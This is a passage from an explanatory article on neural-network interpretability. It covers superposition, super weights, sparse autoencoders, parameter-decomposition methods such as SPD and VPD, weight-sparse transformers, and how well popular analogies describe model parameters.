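Superposition causes errors, so it helps a network only if leaving features out would cause more error. In the example, suppose each feature is present in a fraction p of texts, independently of the others and always at strength 1. The network could give French and recipes one activation each and ignore dogs. It would then be wrong only when the dog feature is present, so its average squared error would be p.

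The triangle makes no error when at most one feature is present. With two present, the squared error is 0.25 for each, or 0.5 together, and with all three it is 3. The average is:

0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

If each feature is present in half of all texts, the triangle does slightly worse than ignoring dogs, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5. If each is present in one text in ten, the triangle's error is 0.0165 against 0.1, and at one in a hundred its error is about 66 times smaller than the error from ignoring dogs. The triangle causes errors only when features appear together, and such overlaps become rare much faster than the features do. Many features of language are absent from most texts, so this arrangement suits them.

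Elhage and colleagues observed the same trade-off in small trained networks that had to pass five features of differing importance through two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were almost always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

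The nonlinear step is essential to this. Shi and colleagues compare reading two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension, with and without the cut at zero. The readings become almost perfect with the cut as the features become rarer, but without it even the best weighted sum explains only half of the variation in each feature, however rare they are.

Larger layers also have more room. If d directions of length one share m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by this much or more:

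√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

Here, the overlap between two directions is the size of the result when one is used to read the other. For three directions in two dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least 0.5, so no arrangement can do better than the triangle. For 50,257 directions, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, in 768 dimensions, this lower bound is only 0.036. The number of directions that can fit with small overlaps grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

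### What researchers have proved and what they have observed

The bound on overlaps is a theorem, and Shi and colleagues also review proofs about how wide a layer must be for its features to be readable. If at most k features are present at once and the next layer reads each one with a fixed weighted sum, the width must grow almost as fast as k². A more elaborate method, which solves for the few features that are present, needs a width roughly proportional to k. In both cases, the total number of possible features matters much less, because the required width grows only with its logarithm. These proofs assume well-chosen directions and do not show that training finds them.

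Features have been observed to form triangles and pentagons in small trained networks. The shapes change with the loss and the data, and correlated features can form clusters or circles instead.

There is less evidence that networks compute in superposition than that they store features this way. Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply the ReLU function separately to 100 rarely present features. At first, the network seemed to handle more features than it had neurons. Later researchers traced this advantage to an unintended extra term in the task. Without the term, the network computed half of the features correctly and ignored the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then used a loss that penalised large errors more heavily, and the network learned to share its neurons. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron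 served 10 to 12 features. Whether a network shares its neurons can therefore depend on the training setup.

Superposition is harder to establish in trained language models because nobody has a list of their true features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treat each token as a feature. They find strong superposition in four families of open-weight models and use it to explain why larger models have a lower loss. They measured only the final step, in which the model scores possible next tokens, not the layers before it.

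A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, even though two neurons are enough to keep them separate and a weighted sum can still recover either one exactly. Random starting values in training can also put two features on the same neuron, even if the network has neurons to spare. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

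The architecture determines which activations a weight multiplies, while training determines the directions of the features. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that these directions need not line up with individual neurons. When they don't, a weight applied to one neuron's activation acts on several features, with or without superposition.

### Neurons that respond to one thing

Some neurons seem to respond to a single feature. Elhage and colleagues point to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, where many neurons clearly correspond to features such as curves. Such neurons appear to be rare in language models. The researchers suggest that applying the nonlinear function to each neuron separately encourages features to line up with neurons, while having more features than neurons works against this. Their small networks can produce both neurons that respond to one feature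 and neurons that respond to several.

However, it is difficult to identify a neuron that responds to one thing. Researchers often look at the texts that activate a neuron most, but people easily find patterns in such selections. Shi and colleagues cite a test by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an older language model. Annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top examples for individual activations, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and only 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A recognisable pattern is therefore weak evidence that a particular neuron is special. In the study by Geva and colleagues, students labelled feed-forward keys using the same kind of evidence.

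Even if a neuron responds to a single feature, its individual weights do not stand for that feature. In the exclusive-or network, h2 responds only when both inputs are on. It needs two weights and a bias to do this, because neither weight can detect the combination alone.

A single weight comes closest to having its own meaning when it connects two neurons that each respond to one thing. If one neuron detects wheels and another detects cars, a positive weight between them makes a wheel count as evidence for a car. This weight stands for a relation between two features, though its size still depends on how the neurons are scaled. Some researchers have tried to get more connections like this by training transformers with most weights held at zero. Others look for larger units with sparse autoencoders or parameter decomposition.

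### Super weights

Removing a single weight can severely damage a model, though very few weights have this effect. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such "super weight" in Llama-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Setting it to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent and made its text gibberish. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, rose from 5.7 to 1,211 on Wikipedia text. When the researchers instead removed 7,000 other weights, including some larger than the super weight, accuracy fell only to 69.2 per cent and perplexity rose only to 6.1. They found super weights in other models too, with at most six in each.

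The super weight in Llama-7B is in the last matrix of an early feed-forward network. It multiplies an unusually large activation and adds the result to one entry of the running total. This produces a huge value that keeps the same position and size through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing the weight reduces this value by 75 per cent.

Removing the super weight also makes common, uninformative tokens more likely. "The" becomes roughly twice as probable, and a comma about ten times as probable. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0 per cent.

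Losing the huge value explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the value, the model regained about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy. Scores on two tests returned to their original levels, but accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage reached only 12.8 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent originally.

Later work confirms the effect but leaves open how common it is. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the super weights listed by Yu and colleagues for five models, and performance collapsed in all five. In OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, removing the two largest weights of the same type had no measurable effect. The researchers take this as evidence that not every model has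 super weights. However, they chose these weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues look for spikes in the activations. The super weight in Llama-7B is not the model's largest weight, so the five other models could have super weights that were not removed.

In a related finding about larger parts of a network, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts, the blocks that such models choose between for each token, are pivotal to the models' computation.

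A super weight can be indispensable without standing for a feature. A feature is a property that some inputs have and others lack, but a super weight produces the same huge value for every prompt, so that value carries no information about whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. This fits earlier researchers' description of such values as acting like biases. Removing a weight shows how much the rest of the network depends on it, but not what it represents.

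Even the super weight's value could be different. In Llama's feed-forward networks, each neuron multiplies the result of its nonlinear step by a second weighted sum of the same inputs. Multiplying the weights of this second sum by 10 and dividing all the weights leading out of the neuron by 10 would leave the model's outputs the same apart from rounding. The super weight, which is one of those outgoing weights, would then be a tenth of its original size but just as indispensable.

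Training a model's most important weights is not necessarily a good way to teach it something new. Subramanian and colleagues trained selected weights of OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions while keeping all the others fixed. When they trained between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights, accuracy fell from 61 per cent to about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it to 64 per cent, though they ran this comparison only once. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so most of the weights trained in the failed runs were probably large but not super weights. Subramanian and colleagues propose that changing each selected weight while its neighbours in the matrix stayed fixed broke relations among the weights that the model relied on.

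## If not single weights, what are the meaningful parts?

Since a single weight rarely has a meaning by itself, researchers have looked for other units. Some search for directions in the activations, and others split the weights into components that each do one job. Researchers can also train a new network with nearly all its weights held at zero, which makes the remaining weights easier to interpret.

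### Directions in the activations

The triangle example started from known directions for French, recipe and dog. A trained language model comes with no such list, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder turns each vector of activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers called latents, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative and most of them zero. Its decoder has one direction, d, for each latent and uses these to rebuild the original vector:

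rebuilt x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant vector

With all directions kept at length one, training minimises:

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large or numerous latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty is needed because the same activations can usually be rebuilt in many ways. In the triangle, (1, 0) is one unit of French, but it is also two units of French plus one each of recipe and dog, since the three directions add up to zero. The latents sum to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the simpler description has the smaller penalty. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents.

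A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input of a feed-forward network and predicts that network's output. A per-layer transcoder does this for one layer, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several layers. Researchers can then trace how latents in early layers influence later ones.

Such methods have uncovered thousands of interpretable concepts, as Christensen and Smith (2025) note in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The methods also work on large models. One sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4 has 16 million latents, but even it loses a lot of information. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, replacing a single layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions makes GPT-4 predict text only as well as it would have after about 10 per cent of its training.

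Another problem is feature splitting, in which one broad latent often breaks up into several narrow ones as the dictionary of latents grows. In the extreme case, a transcoder could give every training text its own latent, which would keep the number of active latents very low without explaining anything. Bushnaq and colleagues compared two per-layer transcoders trained on the same small model, one with about 4,000 latents per layer and one with about 32,000. Of the latents the smaller transcoder used, 57 per cent had more than one close match in the larger one. The size of the dictionary therefore affects which features a researcher finds.

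Even a perfect sparse autoencoder would describe only what a network represents, not how its weights compute it. A transcoder models a step of the computation, but it uses a wider network with its own weights. If a transcoder latent stands for French, it is still unclear which of the original model's weights to change to alter how that model handles French.

### Splitting the parameters

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which decomposes the parameters directly. It treats all the network's weights as one long vector and splits that vector into a sum of component vectors. The components must add up to the original weights, any one input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible. A neuron-by-neuron description would meet the first requirement, but it would be needlessly long and its parts would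 be polysemantic.

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It adds together the components with the highest estimates and trains this partial network to match the full network's output. APD found the right components, with small errors, in three toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. One of these networks computed more functions than it had neurons.

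APD is impractical for larger networks because every component has as many parameters as the whole network. A hundred components for GPT-2 small would require storing 12.4 billion numbers. The user also has to choose in advance how many components should be active, and the method works only for a narrow range of settings.

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed these problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, the same kind of object as a ROME edit. A piece of a 3,072 × 768 matrix needs only 3,840 numbers, compared with 2,359,296 for the whole matrix. SPD learns to predict which pieces matter for each input, so it doesn't need gradient estimates or a fixed number of active components. It checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces. The researchers tested SPD only on toy networks, including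 two that APD struggled with.

Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active pieces. Two pieces in the first feed-forward layer were active only for "obe" and "Bryant", and one only for "Woods". Suppressing these pieces made the correct sport much less likely in the matching sentence and had little effect on the other. This suggests that some facts enter the computation far earlier than the middle layers that Meng and colleagues identified with causal tracing. However, a decomposition based on two sentences can't show what else the pieces do. With so little data, the method may also write new computations into pieces the model doesn't use. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time.

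### How VPD works

The newest of these methods, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the one Bushnaq and colleagues used to split up their 67-million-parameter language model. Like SPD, it writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + a small remainder

Each piece has a reading direction, v, and a writing direction, u. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with v to get a single number, then adds u times that number to the output.

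There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. For example, consider the matrix with rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). It seems only to multiply both activations by 1.5, but it is also exactly the sum of three pieces, one for each direction of the triangle:

| Piece | Reads and writes | Output for a French text, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
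| Recipe | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0.25, −0.43) |
| Dog | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| Sum | | (1.5, 0) |

If the recipe piece, the dog piece or both are removed, the next layer still reads only French, at a strength between 1 and 1.5. Without the French piece, the strength drops to 0.5. The French piece is therefore the important one for this text. (The strength varies because the three directions overlap.)

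VPD trains the pieces to meet four requirements:

1. **They add up to the original weights.** Training shrinks the remainder, and the method treats whatever is left as unimportant for every input.
2. **Few of them matter for any one input.** A separate network reads the model's activations and gives each piece an importance, g, between 0 and 1 at each token. Training penalises high values.
3. **The others can be removed in any combination.** VPD multiplies each piece by g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays in full, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, weakened or removed. The model's predictions should stay nearly the same in every case.
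4. **They are simple.** Each piece has rank one, and an extra penalty discourages pieces that matter for a large share of the text, because such a piece may combine several unrelated jobs.

The third requirement is much stricter than a test that removes all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same number. Removing both changes nothing, so they would seem unimportant, but removing only one shifts the result by 5.

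The stricter test also rules out a decomposition that merely memorises the data. Such a decomposition could have a separate piece for each training text that produces the right output by itself, plus one more piece to make the total match the original weights. Each text would need only one piece, but the pieces would explain nothing about how the network works. The decomposition fails the test because turning on a random selection of the other pieces would ruin the output.

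Trying every combination of tens of thousands of pieces is impossible. SPD draws the values of r at random, which can miss rare but damaging combinations. VPD also searches for these combinations by repeatedly adjusting r in the direction that makes the predictions worse. It then trains the pieces and their importance values so that these values of r do less damage.

### Inside a small language model

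Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model with four layers and a width of 768. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices but left out the embeddings, which hold more than half the parameters. VPD started with 38,912 pieces and ended up using about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one token.

All the pieces together had a loss of 2.72, close to the original model's 2.71. With only the important pieces, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. That percentage is similar to the one for the GPT-4 autoencoder, although VPD decomposed nearly the whole model and the autoencoder replaced a single layer. But the two models differ too much in size for the comparison to show much about which method is better.

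The comparison with transcoders on the same small model is more informative, though it comes from VPD's own developers. At first, VPD reproduced the feed-forward layers with a smaller increase in loss than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts. But VPD had been trained to match the model's final predictions, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained both to match the predictions, the best transcoders raised the loss by only about 0.2, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for VPD.

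The transcoders did this well only under the conditions they had been trained for. When transcoders trained on the original model's activations had to work with the output of the transcoders before them, the loss rose by about 3. Transcoders trained on one another's output failed when given the original model's activations, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of reproducing each layer's computation. VPD's results were similar in both conditions.

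VPD also showed little sign of feature splitting. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when eight times as many were available, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew with dictionary size. To test interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several texts that activated a piece and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, provided very low importance values were ignored.

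VPD's results are more distinctive for attention, which is harder to divide up with transcoders. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In the second layer of this model, one head does this most strongly, but the query piece and key piece responsible extend across several heads, so a researcher who studied the heads separately would have seen several partial versions of one mechanism. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them, while removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect on this.

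### How the model predicts "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6 per cent. Two pathways contribute most to the prediction of "her". One carries information about gender from "princess" to the position of "lost", through the first feed-forward layer and the last layer's attention. Removing one piece of that attention changes the top prediction to "his". The other pathway starts from the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

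The six pieces that make up these two pathways are enough to raise the probability of "her" to 89.5 per cent. But when the researchers let an adversary choose which of the other pieces to keep or weaken, the probability fell below 0.05 per cent. The six pieces are only part of the mechanism, because they support the right answer but don't hold back the parts of the model that favour other answers. A version trained to withstand such attacks needed 150 pieces, and an attack could still lower the probability to 44.3 per cent. The researchers did not try to explain all 150. They suspect that many published circuits look simple only because nobody tested them this way.

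### Editing a piece by hand

If the pieces are mechanisms, changing one should have a predictable effect. The researchers chose a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

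They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the model's behaviour more. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures. The researchers say they picked this task because the model seemed to have pieces devoted to emoticons. The experiment therefore shows that some pieces can be edited meaningfully, but not that editing them is the best way to change a model.

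VPD has other limits. The adversary used in testing can take more steps than the one used in training, and after 320 steps it found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that completely changed the model's predictions. Some pieces still have several functions. For example, one piece in the "her" pathway responds to both female names and scientific text. The method also takes a lot of computation. Based on the published settings, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

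### Networks made mostly of zeros

Researchers use parameter decomposition to try to untangle a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent the tangle during training. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread one feature over many neurons. The researchers also limited the activations, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

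They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task well when everything else was frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

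The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections, each a single weight. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening mark. One detects a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

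Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers in the code needs one closing bracket or, if it is nested inside another list, two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and a high average indicates that the list is nested. The researchers therefore predicted that long lists would dilute the average and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same ones.

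However, these are favourable cases, because the researchers picked three simple-looking circuits to analyse in detail. Each took about a day's work. Freezing everything outside a circuit at once is also a less demanding test than VPD's adversarial one, although Gao and colleagues confirmed that removing the circuit's own parts severely harmed performance.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they are less capable. For a fixed total number of weights, including the zeros, a sparser model is easier to interpret but predicts text less well. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones the same improves both interpretability and prediction, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary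 models. As an alternative, they are experimenting with training sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones, but the results are still preliminary.

### Can anyone read the remaining weights?

A small circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this by setting one feed-forward weight at a time to zero and recording where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules describing these places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

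To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least three-quarters of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else could undo no more than a quarter. The rule could apply to at most half of all tokens, and it had to keep working on ten samples of new text.

| Model | Trained on | Weights at zero | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
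| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | simple stories | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary story model | simple stories | none required | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | general text | none required | 0.4% |

The two story models are the most useful comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Requiring most weights to be zero made the remaining ones about six times as likely to pass, so single weights are hard to read partly because of how developers train networks. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. The ordinary models had hardly any weights with effects that large.

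Even so, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the test, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range for interpretable weights, 12 to 31 per cent. Passing is only a first step towards understanding a weight, because a rule may show that the weight matters near words such as "shouted" and "called" without explaining what it contributes there.

### Is there one true set of parts?

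Braun and colleagues argue that it is justified to call components a network's mechanisms if they add up to its weights, are simple, and are needed only a few at a time. This suggests that a network has particular parts and that a good method will find them. Researchers can check this in toy networks, where they know the right answer. For language models, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a method gives the same result each time.

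Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD five times from different random starting points and matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for the same direction, the reading and writing directions scored about 0.5 on average. Whole pieces, which have to match in both, scored 0.28. Untrained pieces scored 0.13 and 0.01 on these two measures, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way were much more consistent, at 0.81. But consistency alone does not show that a method has found the network's mechanisms, since a method can produce the same wrong result every time.

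The researchers are unsure how seriously to take these scores. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions. This ambiguity goes beyond the symmetries that let different weights compute the same function, because here the weights are fixed and only the way of dividing them changes.

The matrix with rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) shows how this can happen. If all three directions of the triangle are rotated by 30 degrees, the new pieces still add up to exactly the same matrix. The only reason to prefer the original pieces is how they act on the texts. One original piece produces most of the output for a French text, whereas after the rotation two pieces contribute equally. If the texts contained no clear features, there would be no reason to prefer either set.

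Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim prefer to study the weights of sparse networks directly, because a learned decomposition may reflect how it was trained as well as the model's computation. However, the parts a sparse network forms depend on how many nonzero weights its developers allow, so a choice made before the analysis still affects which parts are found.

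## Are parameters like glasses, viewing angles, knobs or brain cells?

Explanations of parameters for general readers nearly always compare them to things like knobs, brain cells or pages in a book. A good comparison leads readers to guess correctly what would happen if someone changed one parameter or added a billion more. Most of the popular ones lead to some correct guesses and some badly wrong ones.

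### Glasses and viewing angles

An informal analogy, with no known published source, compares each parameter to a pair of glasses or a viewing angle. In this analogy, each parameter gives the network another way of looking at the input, so a model with a trillion parameters looks at a sentence in a trillion ways.

A viewing angle comes close to describing a neuron's whole set of incoming weights. Together the weights form a direction, and the neuron's weighted sum measures the input along that direction, much as a shadow shows an object from one angle. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto illustrate this with image recognition. Each weight leading into a neuron belongs to one pixel, so the weights form an image. Among inputs of the same magnitude, the sum is largest for the one that looks most like this image.

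A single weight can't make such a measurement, because it is only one coordinate of a direction. The glasses picture is wrong to treat it as the whole direction. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 2.6 for the activations 3 and 1, and 1 for the activations 3 and −1. The weight 0.6 contributes 1.8 in both cases, so the difference comes from the other weight. In GPT-2 small, whose width is 768, a neuron needs 768 weights for one "view".

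The number of views is therefore far smaller than the number of parameters. GPT-2 small computes 82,944 different weighted sums in its layers, each with its own bias. The same calculation for the full-size GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, gives about 10.6 million:

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 175 billion |
| Weighted sums in the layers | 82,944 | 10.6 million |
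| Feed-forward neurons (included in the row above) | 36,864 | 4.7 million |

The number of views doesn't grow in proportion to the number of parameters, either. Doubling a model's width quadruples the weights in its layers but only doubles the number of weighted sums, because each sum then has twice as many inputs.

In a network, the later layers work on what the earlier layers computed, so changing a weight in the first layer can change what all the others receive. The picture also misses this dependence, because it suggests that the views are independent, like those of several people looking at the same scene. With superposition, the views also overlap.

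### Knobs, dials and sliders

Parameters are probably most often compared to knobs. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) calls them the model's "knobs", and 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* compares training to "tuning the dials on a really big machine". Sargent (2026) called a podcast episode about the inside of an AI model *Nine Billion Knobs*.

Parameters are like knobs in that each is a separate number that training can turn up or down without changing the model's design. The comparison also fits what happens after training, when the settings are frozen. *Un paramètre d'IA, qu'est-ce que c'est*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes a giant equaliser with billions of sliders and calls the finished settings an immense "preset".

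But unlike weights, the knobs on most machines have labels and separate effects. The website SpeakNerd AI compares parameters to the dials of a mixing board and claims that "Each one controls something slightly different." On a real mixing board, the vocals slider makes the vocals louder wherever the drums slider is set, whereas the effect of changing one weight depends on how other weights are set.

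Suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row, 2 and 3, so that the output is 6 times the input. Raising the first weight by 1 makes the output 9 times the input, and raising the second by 1 makes it 8 times. Raising both makes it 3 × 4 = 12 times, not the 11 you would get by adding the two separate effects. If the second weight were −3, raising the first by 1 would lower the multiple from −6 to −9.

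For very small changes, the effects do nearly add up. Raising both weights by 0.01 gives 6.0501, while adding the separate effects gives 6.05. Training relies on this because, as Clubic points out, it moves all the sliders together rather than one by one. The program has to recalculate the gradient after each step because the effect of every slider may have changed.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to label individual weights in ordinary language models with short rules, but could do so for hardly any of the weights they tested. When researchers do find something like a labelled control, it usually consists of many weights. The interpretability company Goodfire describes editing a model through parameter decomposition as "brain surgery", but the edit that changed a small model's emoticons replaced a whole writing direction, and adjusting a single weight would not have had the same effect.

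Some comparisons with machines deal better with interactions. TechTarget describes a parameter as a knob in a giant Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated chain of devices in which each one sets off the next. In *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what’s a parameter?* (MIT Technology Review), Heaven (2026) suggests a planet-size pinball machine with billions of paddles and bumpers. Where a bumper sends the ball depends on how the ball arrived, and a bumper that the ball misses has no effect. A weight's effect depends on its input in the same way. But the pinball comparison understates how much of a dense model takes part, because a ball hits only a few bumpers, while a dense model runs every token through all the weights in its layers.

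### Brain cells and synapses

In *20个大模型术语带你看懂AI变革*, a glossary for the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News, Gao (2025) describes parameters as a model's "brain-cell network". By this analogy, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, is like a human brain with 671 billion added neurons.

Comparing parameters to brain cells confuses the units of a network with the numbers that connect them. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million feed-forward neurons and 175 billion parameters, so calling each parameter a brain cell overstates the number of units by a factor of about 37,000.

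A weight is less like a brain cell than a synapse, the junction through which one brain cell influences another. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) says that parameters describe the connections inside a network, and that such networks are only loosely based on the structure of the brain. The glossary Technically puts the human brain at roughly 100 trillion synapses and calls them "the biological equivalent of parameters". By that estimate, the brain has about 570 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters.

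But synapse counts and parameter counts measure different things. A synapse joins two particular cells, whereas a transformer reuses the weights in its layers for every token, so a text of 1,000 tokens uses each of these weights in 1,000 places. Synapses also change as an animal learns from experience, while a model's parameters stay fixed when people use it. Some of a transformer's connections, the ones attention makes between tokens, aren't parameters.

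Bito's *LLM parameters* describes parameters as synapses that each hold "a tiny piece of information" about language. This description is also misleading because a connection can be necessary for a piece of knowledge without holding an identifiable part of it.

### Skills, facts, pages and features

Other comparisons equate parameters with what a model has learned. *The Secret Life of LLM Parameters*, from the newsletter Make Me Expert, says that a model with 7 billion parameters has "7 billion tiny skills". In its example, when someone asks for a film recommendation, "genre parameters" work out what kind of film would suit them, and "mood parameters" detect whether they want something funny or exciting.

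If this were true, removing the genre parameters would make the model bad at genres but leave it otherwise unchanged. Some capabilities do depend on particular attention heads, but one head in GPT-2 small has 196,608 weights, so even a skill located in a single head would not correspond to a single parameter. The newsletter also claims that attention activates only the relevant parameters, such as "geography parameters" for the word "Paris", but the layers of a dense model apply the same weights to "Paris" and "beautiful" and produce different activations.

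Make Me Expert corrects another misconception, that a model with 70 billion parameters stores 70 billion facts. But replacing facts with skills still wrongly assigns one item to each parameter. Clubic avoids this mistake by explaining that one piece of knowledge can depend on many parameters and that one parameter can play a part in many contexts. Because of this overlap, the parameter count doesn't give the number of facts or skills.

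*Technically* compares a larger model to a 1,000-page encyclopedia and a smaller one to a 100-page book. The comparison works for available space, since blank pages count towards a book's length and random parameters count towards a model's size. It works less well for content, because a reader can open an encyclopedia at "Paris" and ignore the rest, but no parameter can be read alone.

The amount of text a model is trained on is also separate from its parameter count. GPT-3 would have 175 billion parameters even if it had been trained on only one page. According to 3Blue1Brown, a person would need more than 2,600 years to read its actual training text without a break.

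Parameters are sometimes called "features", which can be confusing. TechTarget's explainer mentions this usage but later says that a parameter is not a feature. The mix-up may come from simpler statistical models, which have nearly as many features as parameters. A model that predicts the price of a flat from its area, age and floor has three input features and four parameters, one weight for each feature plus an intercept. Each weight has a meaning, such as the price of an extra square metre. A language model has no such one-to-one match between weights and features.

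IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026) describes GPT-3 as 577 spreadsheets, which is a fair description of its main tables of weights. The first has a row of 12,288 numbers for each token. The writer illustrates these numbers with imaginary columns that each score words for one trait, so that "dog" might get 0.9 for "animalness" and 0.07 for "foodness", but explains that no such column exists. Instead, animal words tend to have similar patterns across the whole row. In a well-known example from Google researchers, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives approximately the numbers for "queen". This calculation uses entire rows, so no single column has to stand for gender or royalty.

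### Megapixels and horsepower

Inside the Black Box's *What is a Parameter?* compares a model's total parameter count to the megapixels that camera makers advertised in the 2000s. The comparison fits how people use the number. More pixels allow more detail, but a poor lens can still produce a blurred photograph. The comparison works less well for individual parameters, because each pixel records one place in the picture, while a parameter has no comparable place in what the model knows.

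TechTarget compares parameter count to horsepower, while warning that more parameters are not always better. Engine size in litres would be a closer match, because a parameter count describes only how the model is built, whereas horsepower measures what an engine can deliver.

### Holograms, compiled programs and one large formula

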